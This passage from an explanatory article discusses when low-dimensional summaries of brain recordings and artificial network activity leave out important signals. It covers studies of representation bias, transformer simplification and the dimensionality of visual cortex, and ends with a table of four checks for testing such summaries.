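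Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025), in *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome*, analysed the same collection of scans area by area. Most visual areas fitted a power law with a slope close to 1, but several higher areas, including parts of the temporal lobe, did not. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a definite set of directions holds most of the signal in these higher areas. That set may still be large, since another measure of dimensionality rose along the visual hierarchy. The study used the method that Pospisil and Pillow found to be biased, and a weak signal could also produce a poor fit.

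Their experiments on networks give clearer evidence that specialisation changes the spectrum. An image network trained without labels had a power-law spectrum. Further training to recognise particular categories made the network more accurate, but its spectrum no longer fitted a power law. A cut-off that suits a specialised area may therefore discard much more signal in a general-purpose one.

### Variance and use in trained networks

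A reliable signal is not necessarily useful, and it is hard to find out which signals matter in a brain. But researchers can choose what an artificial network must compute, then measure how much of the variance in its activity each computation accounts for.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two independent features of a string of binary inputs. One feature was easy, because a weighted sum of the inputs was enough to detect it, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

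The network had to output both the easy and the hard feature, so the difference in their variance does not reflect importance. A tenfold difference in variance is only about a threefold difference in signal size, which the output layer can offset with larger weights. But the leading principal components grouped the inputs by the easy feature and showed little sign of the hard one. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one, so their tuning curves would suggest the wrong function.

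Comparisons between networks were misleading too. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another.

Lampinen and colleagues give two main causes. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Nonlinear features can also have several incompatible representations. For example, these two pairs of units both allow a linear readout to detect whether exactly one of A and B is present:

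| Condition | "A without B", "B without A" | "At least one", "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A alone | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B alone | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Both | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two networks detect when exactly one of two features, A and B, is present. The first has one unit that responds to A alone and another that responds to B alone, and its readout adds their responses. This code cannot distinguish "neither" from "both". The second network has one unit that responds to either feature or both and another that responds only to both, and its readout subtracts the second response from the first. This code cannot distinguish A alone from B alone, so no transformation can fully convert either code into the other, even though both support the same rule. The same problem can affect brain recordings when researchers use the similarity between people's recordings as the ceiling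 for a model's score. Two people may use the same variable but represent it in ways that do not predict each other, and the ceiling would then leave out that variable.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested low-dimensional summaries of a network by putting them back into it. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network had to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

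A transformer finds relevant earlier positions by comparing vectors called queries and keys. Friedman and colleagues ran a transformer with the second layer's queries and keys reduced to their leading directions. With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose patterns of opening and closing had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions often differed from it.

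The leading directions captured coarse properties, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even level, but lost finer distinctions. A version with eight directions made more errors than the original at levels 11 and 12, which were deeper than any in training.

They found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time (a head is a component that looks up information from earlier positions), keeping 16 of its 64 directions. The simplified networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. That head seemed to copy earlier text, which requires precise information about context. Java functions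 with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so not every change of input reveals what a summary leaves out.

These networks were small and their tasks were chosen to test generalisation, so the size of the gaps may be different in large language models. Still, the results show that a summary can match a network almost perfectly on familiar inputs and have serious omissions.

### The case for a few dimensions

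How much a summary's omissions matter depends on what the researcher claims. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, separates two claims that researchers often leave unstated. The weak principle is that reducing dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of recordings. The strong principle is that the brain itself computes with a few underlying signals, and that the many neurons are a noisy, redundant way of producing them. Omissions are acceptable under the weak principle if the summary answers the researcher's question, but they can refute a claim based on the strong one.

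One clear benefit of a low-dimensional summary is that it removes noise. Suppose 100 neurons share a signal with variance 1, and each has independent noise with variance 4. The signal makes up 20% of a single neuron's variance but 96% of the variance of their average. Pospisil and Pillow found a related advantage in the mouse visual cortex, where models predicted the leading population directions over 25% better than they predicted single neurons. A few population dimensions can therefore be easier to describe than any one unit's tuning.

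Removing noise can also discard signals. Humphries notes that some neurons, called soloists, fire largely independently of the rest, so a summary of shared activity leaves them out. Modelling work suggests that in the visual cortex, soloists may be the neurons that respond most consistently to a stimulus.

Some behaviour seems to need only a few dimensions. During the escape gallop of the sea slug *Aplysia*, five to eight dimensions accounted for 80% of the variance in the recorded motor neurons. Adding more dimensions did not improve predictions of the motor output. This comparison is stronger evidence than the 80% alone because it tests whether the omitted activity helps predict the output.

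In one experiment, monkeys moved a cursor using the activity of about 90 recorded units in the motor cortex. This activity ordinarily occupied about ten dimensions. The experimenters then changed how the activity moved the cursor. The monkeys learned faster and gained better control when the new mapping used directions within those ten dimensions than when it used directions outside them. The dimensions therefore reflected a real constraint on what the monkeys could readily learn, at least over the short term.

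Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer a similar defence for image networks. They reduced each network to fewer than ten dimensions that diverse networks share, and found little effect on its similarity to human brain scans. But a similarity score that mostly reflects the leading dimensions would barely change if the others were removed, so the result does not show that the others are unimportant to the networks or the brain.

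Humphries also warns that the same data can support either principle. In about 10,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, 128 dimensions accounted for roughly 86% of the shared variance in spontaneous activity. This number of dimensions is high compared with ten, but only about 1% of the possible number. The recording used half-second time steps, and shorter steps usually give more dimensions because fewer neurons fire together. But curvature can inflate a linear count of dimensions, and Gauthaman and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear description of their data might need fewer.

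### Four checks in order

These disputes are easier to settle for a specific summary and a specific use. The checks below start with those that need only existing recordings and end with those that need new experiments.

| Check | If the summary passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predict held-out combinations | It describes new combinations of the tested variables, within the tested range | The fit misses an interaction or a variable |
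| Decode from the residual | This readout found no further signal with this amount of data | The population carries more information, which may or may not have a use |
| Keep or remove the subspace | The subspace is enough for the measured behaviour, or necessary for it | Other directions contribute, or can take over |
| Repeat on shifted inputs | The earlier conclusions extend to those inputs | They apply only to the original inputs |

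In the earlier population with directions a, b and 0.5 × ab (A and B coded as ±1), a summary that keeps only the separate effects of A and B explains 89% of the variance but leaves out their interaction.

The researcher fits the summary to three of the four conditions and predicts the held-out combination. The prediction is right along the first two directions but wrong by 2 along the third, four times the error in a fit to all four conditions. Overall, it is no closer to the true response than the average of the other three conditions. Leaving out random trials instead of a whole condition would not reveal this. The researcher should compare the error with trial-to-trial noise, since a prediction built from three measured averages also combines their noise.

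The residual is what remains after subtracting the summary's prediction from each response. With the same noise as before, a linear readout of the residual alone still identifies whether A and B match on 98% of trials, but it does no better than chance at identifying A or B alone. A researcher who looked only for the variables in the summary would conclude that nothing was left. It is therefore better to try to decode combinations, the identity of each stimulus and any variables the summary omits.

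The researcher should fit the summary on one set of trials, train the readout on another and test it on a third. Shuffling the labels gives the accuracy expected by chance. The readout should also combine many weak directions. If two stimuli differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation along each of 400 independent directions, a readout of one direction is right 52% of the time, but the best readout of all 400 is right 84% of the time. Learning 400 weights takes a lot of data, so a readout's failure in a small recording is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

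Even a large recording cannot prove that the residual is empty. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation uses the intermediate results, but no simple readout can recover them. Brains and networks probably use more accessible codes, partly because this kind of calculation is slow.

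After a readout finds information in the residual, the researcher still needs to test whether the system uses it. In a network, one test keeps only the summary's directions, sets the others to their average values, and measures the output. The opposite test removes the summary's directions and keeps the rest. Both tests should cover more than one behaviour. In the example, keeping only the directions for A and B leaves a readout for A almost perfect but reduces a readout for the match rule to chance. Removing them has the opposite effect.

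If behaviour survives both tests, the system probably has the information in two places. If behaviour survives neither, the system needs signals from both places. Researchers can rarely control whole directions of activity so precisely in animals. The cursor experiment is a partial substitute, because the experimenters chose which directions controlled the cursor.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that a successful intervention does not show that researchers have found every cause, because they usually choose their targets with methods that favour strong signals. A strong intervention may also overwhelm other signals that normally contribute.

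Searching for a direction that changes the output can also mislead researchers. A network might have one direction that carries A but that later layers ignore, and another that is always zero on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if it were active. The activation along the diagonal between them varies with A. Replacing an input's value along that diagonal with the value from an input where A differs will activate the second direction and change the output, even though the network doesn't use A this way on ordinary inputs.

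Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods of this kind can create such illusions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that their definition of an illusion would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions observed in practice came from how they trained and evaluated the method. Whichever side is right, researchers can check whether the altered activity stays within the range that ordinary inputs produce.

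The remaining check is to repeat the others on inputs that differ from those used to build the summary. Rare variables are a good place to start. A variable coded as ±1 has a variance of 1 if it is present half the time, but only about 0.08 if it is present 2% of the time. Principal components fitted to inputs where the variable is rare could easily omit a direction that dominates when it is common.

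The researcher should first test the summary without refitting it. If it fails, refitting it to both sets of inputs with the same number of dimensions helps identify the cause. A clear improvement suggests that the original inputs were too narrow. If there is little improvement, the system may need more dimensions or a different kind of description. Friedman and colleagues suggest that broader data might close some of the gaps they found, but important features could still be too weak for the leading directions to capture.

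It is better to compare a network's original and simplified outputs input by input than to compare their overall accuracy, because two versions that are each right 75% of the time could agree on only half of the inputs. A simplified version can also be more accurate than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to its highest-scoring match, the bracket network became slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, which means the simplified version failed to predict the original's output on some of those inputs.
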